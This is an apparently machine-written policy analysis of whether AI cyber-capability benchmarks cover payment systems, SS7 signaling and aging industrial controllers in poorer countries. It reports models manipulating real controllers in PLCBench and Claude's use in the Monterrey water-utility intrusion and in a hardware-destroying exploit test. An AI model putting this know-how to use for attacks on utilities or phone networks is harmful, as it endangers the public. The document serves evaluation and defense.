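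The exploit benchmarks are a particularly poor proxy for the ability to attack SS7. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can exploit bugs in a program. SS7's central weakness is in the standard itself, so even software that follows it perfectly cannot verify who sent a message. Exploiting that weakness requires understanding how several companies' systems interpret a message, which is a different skill from corrupting a browser's memory. High ExploitGym scores might still correlate with skill at attacking signaling networks, but nobody appears to have shown that they do.

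LENS comes closest to a direct test. Four language models attempted its labeled fields, which measure one relevant skill, judging whether part of a Diameter message is exploitable. But LENS isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it doesn't test whether a model could carry out a complete attack against a defended network, and no developer has tied the score to a safety threshold. Academics have therefore partly tested Diameter, for one skill. The main AI evaluations still don't test SS7, and neither study's main results are about it.

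Realistic test environments are scarce partly because the signaling industry is closed. Miller and Lange describe its operators, equipment makers and carriers as largely inaccessible to outside security researchers. Evaluators can't responsibly test a model on a live network, where a mistake could interrupt emergency calls. A good replica would need at least two operators, a link between them, simulated subscribers and working firewalls.

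Records of real attacks are also scarce. *Unsupervised Cross-Protocol Anomaly Analysis in Mobile Core Networks via Multi-Embedding Models Consensus* (Garg and Amaral Cejas, 2026) presents a system for detecting suspicious signaling. The researchers combined SS7, Diameter and other messages into 219,294 records, each covering one subscriber for one minute. They had too few labeled attacks to test the system on, so they created artificial anomalies by swapping details between records.

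Six language-processing models then looked for unusual records. Of all the records, 44% were flagged by at least one model, but only 1% were flagged by all six. Every record that five or more models flagged was artificial. The system can evidently spot the contradictions the researchers planted, but this doesn't show that it would catch a real attacker. An AI evaluator who used artificial traffic for the defense in a test would face the same uncertainty.

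The shortage is less severe for newer networks. Lin and colleagues used seven open-source core networks and a simulator, so an AI developer could already build a modest test of 4G or 5G systems without borrowing anything from a phone company. Commercial 2G and 3G equipment is probably harder to obtain and set up realistically, but those networks still carried about half of Africa's mobile connections in 2024.

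## Older industrial controllers

AI evaluators have tested industrial controllers much more than mobile money or signaling, sometimes with real controllers. It is less clear how much these tests cover the aging equipment that many utilities in poorer countries run.

### How a controller runs a water tank

Suppose a town stores its drinking water in a tank on a hill. A sensor measures the water level and sends it to a controller. The controller's program starts a pump when the tank is less than 40% full and stops it at 80%. The controller runs this program continuously, often many times a second, using the latest water level each time.

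An operator in a control room watches the level on a screen and can change the 40% and 80% limits, respond to alarms, or send somebody to shut a valve by hand.

An attacker who controlled this loop could make the tank overflow or leave the town without water. But changing one value may have no physical effect, because the controller may overwrite it in the next cycle or the operator may notice the rising water and step in. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *PLCBench* that an evaluator has to check what happened to the water, not only whether the controller accepted a command.

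### Why old controllers stay in service

A utility that keeps an old controller saves money and loses little, because the controller's job stays the same for as long as the tank and pump last. Replacing it means stopping the pump, rewriting and testing the program, and sometimes rewiring the cabinet. In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, Sabin (2026) notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that even testing an upgrade can disrupt a service people depend on. A utility that has to import the parts and hire an engineer from abroad probably has even more reason to wait.

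Older controllers often exchange messages with other machines without authentication, meaning that they don't check who sent a command. For decades, isolation was the main protection for industrial equipment, according to *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), an article from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. There seemed to be little need to check the sender if only machines inside the plant could send a command. Early controllers also had little memory to spare for authentication, and a forgotten password could be dangerous in an emergency.

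Many utilities later connected their plants to office networks or the internet so that staff could monitor them remotely. This ended the plants' isolation, but the old controllers still accepted every message as genuine. SS7 has much the same problem. A utility is in a better position than a phone company, though, because it can restrict access to its own network without the agreement of a thousand other companies.

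Old equipment can also be fragile. Sabin reports that unexpected traffic can upset industrial systems, so even a failed attack may disrupt a plant. Most AI evaluations score a failed attempt as zero, which could understate the danger to such a plant.

### Regional figures and their limits

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, blocked malicious software on 20.5% of the industrial computers it protected worldwide in the second quarter of 2025. The share was highest in Africa, at 27.8%, and lowest in northern Europe, at 11.2%. But Censys, an American security company that scans the internet, found few industrial systems in Africa that were reachable online. Of the roughly 145,000 it counted in 2024, 38% were in North America, 35% in Europe and only 0.5%, or about 700, in Africa.

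The companies measure different things. Kaspersky's figure is the share of computers used in industry on which its software blocked malware. Most of these are ordinary machines, such as the one that runs the operator's screen, and much of the malware was not aimed at industrial equipment in particular. Kaspersky's customers are also not a random sample of the world's utilities, and the US has banned sales of its software.

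Censys counts systems, so regions with more equipment online tend to have higher totals. Suppose one country has 100,000 controllers, 2,000 of them exposed, and another has 2,000, with 100 exposed. The first has 20 times as many exposed controllers, but only 2% of its controllers are exposed, compared with 5% in the second. Scans can also count decoys as real systems, and miss equipment connected through private mobile networks. Neither company's figure shows how old the controllers are or what share of a country's controllers an attacker could reach.

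Rich countries have exposed controllers too. In April 2026, a US government advisory described attacks by Iranian-affiliated groups on water utilities in 12 states, according to the news site Forkast. The attackers altered operators' displays, disabled alarms and locked staff out of controllers. A second advisory, in August, warned about exposed controllers without naming an attacker. Zhou and colleagues also mention a destructive attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 that involved both industrial devices and office computers.

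### Getting from the office network to the controllers

Attackers often reach a utility's office computers first, then have to find a way to the equipment. AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates an attack of this general kind in seven steps. AISI compared models released through February 2026. The newest were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and their best run completed three.

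Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 did not finish the range either. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

These successes are hard to interpret, as was the earlier version's failure in the IT part of the range. AISI doesn't say in its announcement whether the model used weaknesses in the industrial equipment or only in the ordinary computers around it. The model got through the industrial part in those three runs, but a model could finish such a range mainly because it had become better at attacking office networks. Its success would then be little evidence of how well it handles a controller.

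AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", doesn't settle the question. It simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, though its name suggests a power company, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. Recent successes on it suggest that the best models could also get through the office part of an industrial range, but they aren't new results for "Cooling Tower".

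Booz Allen Hamilton reported that, in its own isolated industrial laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The models started from a compromised system at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

The result is useful because it combines the route through the network with a physical effect. But "met every objective" does not give a success rate, since a model that failed nine times and succeeded on the tenth attempt would also have met its objective. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it sells protection for industrial systems.

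### Understanding industrial systems

An attacker who reaches the equipment still has to work out what it does. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested this on digital substations. A substation changes voltage and contains the breakers that protect power lines. In a digital substation, the devices exchange information over a network instead of through separate copper wires.

The researchers gave five models 81 tasks. In 30 of them, the model answered questions about configuration files from real hardware, such as how many devices the substation had and what voltages it operated at. Another 30 used recordings of network traffic. The other 21 required the model to act on a live system, such as by changing the state of a circuit breaker. A program checked the state of the simulated device, so the model could not pass by reporting success.

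GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 86.4% overall, and the small GPT-5 nano scored lowest, with 43.3%. The stronger models made almost no mistakes listing the equipment in a configuration file. They had more trouble with live systems, where they had to complete several actions in the right order and keep track of what had changed.

The researchers then gave the models special tools that handle the details of industrial messages. These made a large difference on the live tasks:

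| Model | General tools only | With industrial tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 98% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 40% | 57% |

With the specialized tools, Qwen3.5 did better than GPT-5.1 without them. A low score from a model with only general tools is therefore not very reassuring, because one skilled programmer can write specialized tools for many unskilled people to use. Expert guidance had a similar effect in LENS, the phone-network study.

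CritBench covers industrial systems, but not old ones. Its tasks follow a modern standard, and its live tasks ran on a software stand-in for real equipment. A substation with 1970s relays that communicate by copper wire has no digital network of the kind that standard describes. If it has a remote-control link, an attacker would face a different problem from most of those in the benchmark.

The security company Frenos tested how well models could plan, without having them carry out the plans. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for the steps to a specific objective. According to Sabin, three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The strongest American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5% of attempts, and the strongest foreign one in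 36%.

Frenos made 2,520 such attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. But it did not name the models, so the cause is hard to identify. The weaker frontier models might have refused more often, or they might have worked poorly with the fairly simple program that Frenos used to run them. The models also only produced plans, which Frenos did not test on equipment.

Alias Robotics reports that its AI agent solved 32 of 34 challenges, led for part of the time and finished sixth in a 2025 industrial security contest run by the company Dragos. Alias Robotics is reporting on its own product, and the contest had the usual limits of capture-the-flag tasks.

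### From access to a physical effect

PLCBench (August 2026) is the most informative of these tests because it follows an attack through to the physical process. Zhou and colleagues connected four real commercial controllers to computer simulations of four processes: a single water tank, a heating process, a mixing and evaporation process, and a set of four linked tanks. The simulations supplied the sensor readings and responded to the controllers' commands, so an attack could not cause a real flood or fire.

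The model started each run with network access to the controller. It received a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping the water level in the tank too high for 30 seconds. It received no information about how the controller communicated or which of its stored values mattered. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

The researchers first checked that each goal was achievable and that the process stayed normal for an hour if nobody interfered. After each run, a program applied fixed rules to independent records of the network, the controller and the process, without using the model's account of its actions.

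Five models made three attempts on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs. Their progress was as follows:

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found how the controller communicates | 191 |
| Read data from it | 142 |
| Changed a stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that matters to the process | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
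| Achieved the full goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures came at two points. In 98 runs, the model failed to read any data. In 62 others, it changed a relevant value but could not keep the process in the harmful state, because the controller's program or the physics of the process counteracted the change. Almost no runs failed between those points, since the model changed a relevant value in 137 of the 142 runs where it read data.

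The overall success rate is the product of the rates at these stages:

142/240 × 137/142 × 75/137 = 59% × 96% × 55% = 31%.

If every run had read data and the later rates had stayed the same, the total would have been about 53%. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, replacing the four real controllers with software controllers that shared one interface. All 60 runs changed a relevant value, and half achieved the full goal. An evaluator who uses a single software controller to save money may therefore remove one of the main obstacles a model would meet on varied hardware.

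GPT-5.5 achieved the goal in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models together managed 37 of 192 (19%). GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on all 16 combinations, but it succeeded all three times on only nine. Two of the four controllers were especially hard for the weaker models, three of which never read any data from either controller in a combined 72 attempts.

The researchers counted refusals as failures, so some of the failures could be refusals. But refusals can't be the main explanation for one of the two controllers, because most of the runs that found its service but failed to read data used all 100 actions. The experiment can't show exactly what made the two controllers difficult, since each differed from the others in several ways.

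Zhou and colleagues expect this kind of obstacle to shrink. They call unfamiliar interfaces "friction" rather than a lasting defense, since a good enough model can work them out during the attack. In a matched test of 90 runs with more detailed process readings and 90 without, the added detail raised the success rate after a relevant change from 44% to 64%. The researchers recommend that utilities restrict access to controllers, check commands that could affect the process, and keep important safety devices independent of the controller.

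PLCBench covers only part of a real attack. The model doesn't have to break into the utility, no operator responds, and 30 seconds of high water in a simulated tank is much less serious than a flooded pumping station. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's best model, so the strongest models of December 2026 would probably score higher than 79%.

In a test, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to help adapt an exploit for one controller so that it would work on another. Water utilities use controllers of this type, according to Jones (2026), *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) reports that the process accidentally destroyed hardware and that the AI still needed significant human guidance.

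Specialists guided the model, so the test doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice. The accident may matter more for poorer countries. An attacker who only wants to look around or demand a ransom could destroy a controller by mistake, and a utility without a spare might wait a long time for a replacement.

### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, unidentified attackers who made extensive use of Claude broke into the municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos to assess the threat to the utility's industrial systems.

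The attackers got into the utility, and Claude helped direct them toward its industrial equipment. HEAL Security's *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems* calls this one of the earliest known cases in which attackers used AI to identify industrial control systems and attempt to access them. Attempting to access these systems falls well short of controlling them, so the case is evidence that AI can help attackers notice industrial equipment in a network they have entered, but not that it can help them operate that equipment.

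It's hard to know how much Claude helped, because nobody can rerun the attack without it. It most plausibly helped by providing knowledge. Without Claude, people who had come to steal government records might not have recognized an industrial system or known why it mattered. Skilled industrial attackers would have gained much less.

Mexico is an upper-middle-income country, so the Monterrey case is not an example from the poorer group. The utility serves a large industrial city and probably has more staff and money than most utilities in low-income countries. The case became known because Gambit's researchers recovered a large collection of material linked to the attackers. Similar intrusions at smaller utilities could easily go unnoticed if the attackers are more careful and the power and water stay on.

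### Whether the tests cover old equipment

By the standard used for mobile money and signaling, industrial controllers count as directly tested, because models in PLCBench worked on real ones. Coverage of older controllers is thinner:

| Test | What the models worked on | Covers older controllers? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial network | Unclear |
| CritBench | Files, traffic and a software stand-in for a modern substation | No |
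| PLCBench | Four real controllers, simulated processes | Partly |
| Booz Allen's test | Laboratory with physical equipment | Unclear |
| Forescout's test | Real controllers | Unclear |
| Frenos's test | Written attack plans | No |
| Dragos contest | Industrial security puzzles | Unclear |

The entry for PLCBench is "partly" because one of its four controllers belongs to a product line that goes back to the 1990s. The paper doesn't give the age of the individual devices, and the researchers did not choose them to represent what utilities in poorer countries own. They also wrote new control programs for the experiment. A real plant of the same age may run a program that several engineers have altered over 20 years with little documentation, which could make it as hard for a model to interpret as it is for a new employee.

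Most of this testing also comes from universities and security companies, though AISI's "Cooling Tower" is the main exception. A developer could learn a lot from a PLCBench score, but none of the thresholds described earlier depends on one.

PLCBench's lack of an operator may be less of a flaw when assessing risks to poorer countries. An hour without any human response is unrealistic at a large plant, where people watch the screens day and night. It is much more realistic at a small water utility where one technician covers several towns and goes home in the evening.

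## Whether results on tested systems carry over to untested ones

Some evidence suggests that skill at attacking office networks partly carries over to payment platforms, phone signaling and old controllers. If it carried over fully, the gaps in testing would hardly matter. But most of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge, and there is too little of it to estimate a model's performance on one kind of system from its score on another.

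### The case that security skill is general

Many weaknesses come from the same few mistakes. For example, a website may show one customer's orders to another, a phone network may accept any message about a subscriber, and a controller may accept any command, all because they don't check who is making the request. A person who understands this mistake in one system can often recognize it in another after reading about that system, and a model may be able to do the same.

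Models that score well on one test also tend to score well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single number for general capability, which predicts its scores well on a wide range of benchmarks. But an analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern that this number doesn't capture, strong coding combined with weak vision and math, which is common in Claude models.

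In the closest equivalent for security, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of ten models on 23 tasks from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The tasks included rating the severity of a flaw, identifying the group behind an attack and choosing a remedy. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. This combination captured 95.25% of it, far more than one would expect from 23 unrelated skills. Tasks with similar content tended to rank the models similarly, but similar content explained only part of the agreement between tasks.

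A capable model also doesn't need to know a system in advance, because it can read the manual or experiment. GPT-5.5 figured out how unfamiliar controllers worked in PLCBench, and the two models that solved AISI's "Zero Energy" range found routes through the network that its builders had not intended.

Poorer countries also run Windows, Linux, Android and ordinary web applications. If an employee's account at a payment company can move money, an attacker who breaks in through the office computers may never need a flaw in the payment software. A test on an office network covers much of the difficult part of such an attack.

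Shared technology can also spread one failure across many institutions. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, told financial firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through technology they share. The OECD's *Cybersecurity and geopolitical risks in financial markets* warns about dependence on outside suppliers and about systemic risk in developing regions that are digitizing quickly.

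### What the correlations leave out

Models' scores on two kinds of system can be highly correlated without being equally high. Suppose three models succeed in 90%, 60% and 30% of attempts on websites, and in 9%, 6% and 3% of attempts on an obscure payment platform. The correlation is perfect, but using the website scores as estimates of success on the platform would overstate it tenfold.

Berriche and colleagues tested models ranging from small ones with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Large models beat small ones at most things, so almost any set of tasks would show a strong common pattern across this range. The pattern might be much weaker among the few frontier models that worry evaluators most. The tasks were also questions rather than live attacks, and in four of the eight benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions mainly tested knowledge.

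Some evidence in the same study seems to point the other way. Two benchmarks both tested how well models rate the severity of flaws, yet they ranked the ten models quite differently. The agreement between the rankings was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If there are no ties, this means that about 29 of the 45 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings and 16 were in the opposite order. Two tests of how well models identify attackers agreed even less, at 0.24.

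Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between tests of the same skill to scoring rules. For example, one of the tests on attackers could give credit for naming a group related to the right one, while the other accepted only the right group. The low agreement is therefore better evidence that the tests are unreliable than that the skills are separate, and it doesn't show that results on a browser would fail to carry over to a phone network.

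Some of the measurement faults caused large errors. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model scored 0.3%, from stray letters in the error messages. Raising the limit to 16 brought its score to 81.4%. When the researchers ran all the benchmarks under common rules, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

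Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for live attacks on office networks, payment platforms and signaling. The general pattern is therefore good evidence that a much stronger model will usually be stronger elsewhere too, but it can't show how well that model would do there.

### Where skill may not carry over

Sparse documentation is the best-supported reason for doubt. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, gave models multiple-choice questions like those in professional certification exams. They took 80%, a typical passing grade, as the standard for a human professional:

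| Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|
| General computer security | Best models nearly perfect |
| Cisco networking | Best models pass |
| Concepts of industrial security | Many of the best models pass |
| A formal standard for industrial security | One model passes, with 81% |
| Procedures for one company's security products | No model passes; the best scores 62.4% |

The hardest questions were about Fortinet products, which protect ordinary company networks. The need for specific details seems to have lowered scores more than the change from office to industrial systems did. This is moderate evidence that results carry over to industrial systems in general, but it also suggests that they may not carry over to any particular product, even a mainstream one.

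Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a passing score on the industrial standard. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse on it, so progress on popular benchmarks doesn't guarantee progress on specialized material.

These results probably understate what an attacker could do now. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer from memory, whereas an agent with a manual could look up the details. Keppler and colleagues also took their questions from websites where test-takers tend to share the ones they found difficult. But an agent can look up the details only if the attacker can get the manual. For a payment platform built by one phone company, the only good description may be on that company's own computers.

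Special hardware and closed protocols create a different problem, because reading about a system can't replace practice on it. Programmers publish millions of examples of web code, and a model can test its attacks on a free copy of the software. It can practice on a signaling network or a 30-year-old controller only if somebody supplies the equipment.

A model's effect on scams could be weaker or stronger in local languages. A model that writes persuasive English may write clumsy Twi, so a test of English scams could overstate the danger to a Ghanaian trader. But a foreign criminal who speaks no Twi would gain more from a model that writes it passably than from one that improves English they already write fluently. Uplift might therefore be largest in the languages the model writes worst. A test in English can't show which effect is stronger.

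Some attacks also depend on institutions as much as on code. Whether a thief can cash out stolen mobile money depends on how cash agents check customers, how fast a company freezes accounts, and whether it shares warnings with banks, none of which is in the software's manual. Attackers' aims may differ as well. According to the World Bank's *Beyond just IT*, most cyber incidents in emerging markets have financial motives, as in rich countries, but protest and espionage account for a larger share than they do there, and public administration is by far the most affected sector. A test of whether an AI can steal a company's data may be a poor guide to whether it can paralyze a land registry.

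### The claim that evaluations don't travel

Ireri and colleagues make the most general argument against assuming that results carry over, using two ideas from research on fairness in software. In the "framing trap", an evaluator tests a model's outputs but leaves out the people and infrastructure around it. In the "portability trap", a solution that worked in one society misleads or does harm in another.

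They support the claim with an example from medicine, where researchers have warned against using a model trained on one population to treat a very different one without new checks. They also answer the objection that African doctors have long learned from textbooks based on Western patients. They argue that doctors adjust to local conditions as they practice, but an AI system may not.

This argument applies only partly to cyberattacks. A diagnostic tool may never get feedback that its advice was wrong, but an attacking agent usually gets immediate feedback on whether a command worked and can try something else. Also, a medical model that fails to adapt to a clinic in Malawi harms patients, whereas if an attacking model fails to adapt to a Malawian payment system, customers keep their money. When results don't carry over, the test may therefore have exaggerated the danger, so the argument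 supports uncertainty about untested systems rather than expecting the worst.

Ireri and colleagues also discuss other researchers' question of how anyone can be confident after exploring only 0.001% of the possible interactions with a model. They answer that nobody can be. But a small share can be enough if the sample is random. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen people in a country of 50 million reaches only 0.002% of them, yet can estimate the country's views to within about 3 percentage points. AI evaluators instead choose software that they can easily obtain, reset and score, so even a much larger number of tests would not represent the software they leave out.

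### Three errors in reading a mainstream score

A model's score on mainstream systems can overstate its ability on unfamiliar ones. A model that breaks into most simulated office networks might fail to communicate with a particular controller at all, as several models did in PLCBench.

A score from tests of current software alone can also understate the risk where defenses are weaker. A model that fails against a fully updated browser might succeed easily against one last updated three years ago.

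An exploit score may also miss other kinds of harm, such as scams. The World Bank's *Major trends shaping finance in emerging markets today* puts exposure to digital scams at 71% in Tanzania and 65% in Mozambique. Adjusting an exploit score cannot produce an estimate of how many more people a scammer with AI would deceive.

A test aimed at the right kind of harm can still measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that some scammers write implausible emails so that skeptical people ignore them and the scammers spend time only on the most trusting victims. If Herley is right, a test that rewards fluent, believable emails could give a low score to the model such scammers would find most useful.

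An evaluator can partly correct for the first two errors by lowering the estimate for an unfamiliar system and raising it for a poorly defended one. These adjustments may partly cancel out, but they are unlikely to do so exactly. If the evaluation missed a type of harm, the evaluator needs a separate test for it.

### Capability, exposure and defense

Risk depends on what a model can do, how many systems and people attackers can reach, and how well defended those targets are. An evaluator who knows only the model's capability can easily misjudge which of two risks is greater.

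Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its attacks on undefended office networks. At a rich bank, defenders stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which leaves a success rate of 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. On an unfamiliar payment platform in a poorer country, the model would succeed in only 30% of attacks without defenders. But the defenders there stop only 20% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so the success rate is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. An attack on the platform is twice as likely to succeed as one on the bank, even though the model is worse at attacking the platform.

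AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. But the lack of defenders makes the ranges more realistic for an organization with nobody watching its network. The same result could therefore exaggerate the danger to a large London bank and be about right for the office computers of a small rural one.

Weak cyber defenses are common in the countries least able to withstand an attack. The World Bank reports that 77% of the emerging and developing economies with high financial-sector risk also have weak cyber defenses. This figure doesn't cover all poorer countries, because the bank identified these economies by the fragility of their financial systems. The group may also be small, since the bank describes financial risks as elevated in "several" emerging and developing economies, most of them lower-income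 countries in sub-Saharan Africa or in a region that runs from North Africa to Pakistan. The 77% could be ten of 13 economies, for example. The World Bank's *Finance and Prosperity 2026* (2026) also describes weak financial institutions in those two regions as especially vulnerable.

For comparison, 12% of high-income countries have relatively weak cyber capacity, according to The New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), which attributes the figure to the bank's 2025 report. The two percentages don't isolate the effect of income, because one describes financially fragile economies and the other describes rich countries in general. The gap would probably be smaller if the comparison included stable poorer countries.

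Defenses also change. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams for responding to cyber incidents in Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Sierra Leone, and an upgraded one in Rwanda. It credits years of support with helping to make Ghana the top performer in cyber resilience in Western and Central Africa. Ghana's banks still suffered serious disruption in November 2026, so a good national ranking doesn't mean every bank is safe. The support may have helped the country contain the attacks, but nobody can observe how Ghana would have fared without it.

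AI may widen the gap in the meantime. Mauricio Sanchez, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, argues in Developing Telecoms' *How AI is exposing cybersecurity weaknesses in emerging markets* that attackers everywhere get the latest models at once, while defenders still depend on local budgets and staff. He adds that many emerging markets are improving quickly and could close some of the gap by buying security as a managed service.

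### What ten attempts can show

Evaluators often run a model on a cyber range only ten times, and AISI has reported three completions in ten attempts for several combinations of model and range. Luck has a large effect on results from so few attempts, so the true success rate may be well above or below 30%.

For three successes in ten attempts, the usual 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about 2.5% of the time. A rate below 7% or above 65% would make the observed result even less likely.

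A model that never succeeds in testing may still be dangerous. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, an evaluator would need 59 straight failures to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%.

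Small samples also make progress hard to measure. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had not completed the industrial range "Cooling Tower", and in May a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier version had also made ten attempts and the two versions were equally good, all three successes would belong to the newer version by chance about 11% of the time. AISI has other evidence that the newer version was better, including its results on "The Last Ones", but the industrial results alone would not prove it.

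Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. NIST reports that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. The interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The first few failures might alert the defenders at a company with good monitoring, but the attacker can start again if nobody reads the alerts.

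All these intervals apply only to the range that produced the data, with the same model, tools and token budget. They account for chance variation between a few runs of one test, but not for differences between that test and another system. AISI similarly says that its time horizons hold only for tasks like those in its own set.

If nobody has tested an AI against a system, there are no attempts from which to estimate its success rate, *p*. The chance of seeing no successes in zero attempts is (1 − *p*)⁰, which equals 1 for any *p*. The data therefore can't rule out any success rate from 0% to 100%, and any narrower estimate has to rely on an assumption about how results on tested systems carry over to this one.

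An evaluator can at least make that assumption explicit. Suppose experts judge that a model's success rate on a payment platform is between 0.2 and 1.5 times its rate on an office network. The table shows the resulting estimates if the model succeeds on the office network 30% of the time:

| Attempts on the office network | Interval for the office network | Estimate for the payment platform |
|---|---|---|
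| 10 | 7% to 65% | 1% to 98% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 4% to 60% |
| Unlimited | Exactly 30% | 6% to 45% |

The first 100 office tests narrow the estimate a good deal, and further tests narrow it somewhat more. But even an unlimited number would leave a range of 6% to 45%, which comes entirely from the experts' guess. Even a few attempts on the payment platform would provide evidence that office tests cannot.

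### Which inferences are sound

A model's high score on mainstream systems is a good reason to worry about untested ones. Poorer countries run some of the same software, and an attacker may not need to exploit anything else. There is evidence that models that are better at some tasks tend to be better at others, which makes it more likely that a very strong model could also attack specialized systems. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organizations, not only for those resembling a test network.

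But the success rate does not carry over. A model that solves 60% of office ranges could solve 5% or 90% of realistic tests on payment platforms. Large differences between models are more likely to carry over than small ones. If one model succeeds four times as often as another on several unrelated tests, it is probably also more dangerous to a phone network. A lead of three percentage points on one benchmark is almost no evidence of this.

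A low score is weak reassurance, partly because a faulty setup or a small token budget can hide a model's ability even on the tested system, as happened when GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. Low scores also go out of date quickly. According to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the "Zero Energy" range, which two newer OpenAI models have solved.

How much a low score on a mainstream test should reassure people depends mainly on how often a model that can attack the untested system would get a low score. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a model can break into a certain old payment system, and that half of the models that can't break in would get low scores. If only 5% of the models that can break in would get low scores, a low score reduces the estimate from 40% to about 6%. If 30% of them would, the estimate falls only to about 29%.

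The 5% figure might be reasonable for a payment system as well defended as the test network. For an old system that nobody monitors, 30% seems more plausible, because the mainstream test may be harder than the real attack.

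## How coverage could be widened, and at what risk

Evaluators could reduce the uncertainty about how well models can attack payment platforms, phone signaling and old controllers by testing models on closer approximations of those systems. They could add new systems to their simulated networks, use real equipment in closed laboratories, or run private tests with the companies that operate the systems. Where none of this is possible, they could ask experts. All of these options use money or skilled time that could also go to defending the systems.

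### Adding systems to existing ranges

Extending an existing cyber range is probably the cheapest way to add a new test. AISI could, for example, add an invented wallet company to a simulated network, with a ledger, rules on limits and reversals, and links to two invented banks. A model that got into the company's office computers would then have to work out how the three institutions' records fit together. AISI or a security company such as Irregular could build this without any real company's software or permission. Because the systems would be invented, the test would show whether a model could handle the kind of problem that payment systems pose, but not whether it could get into M-Pesa.

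In *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full chain of attack steps uses about 100 million tokens. The table multiplies their July 2026 prices by ten, a common number of attempts on AISI's ranges, and separately by 59, the number of consecutive failures that would rule out a success rate above 5%.

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 59 attempts |
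|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $295,000–$590,000 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and similar | about $1,000–$2,000 | $10,000–$20,000 | $59,000–$118,000 |
| Cheapest models | $50–$100 | $500–$1,000 | about $3,000–$6,000 |

The builders' wages are an additional cost. An AI developer could easily afford even the largest sum in the table, but a university in Nairobi probably couldn't.

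IMF staff argued in June 2026 that AI heightens systemic risk particularly through shared digital infrastructure and common service providers. By that reasoning, evaluators should add a simulated payment switch, which links many institutions, before adding another simulated bank.

### Testing on a small budget

Ireri and colleagues advise African researchers to start from free tools that others can extend. One is Inspect, AISI's framework for building tests that other teams can repeat. A Ghanaian team, for example, could use Inspect to run the model and record what it does, and write only the payment tasks itself. But the tools don't supply local data or languages, and a test in a stable simulation may miss what happens when the power or internet keeps failing.

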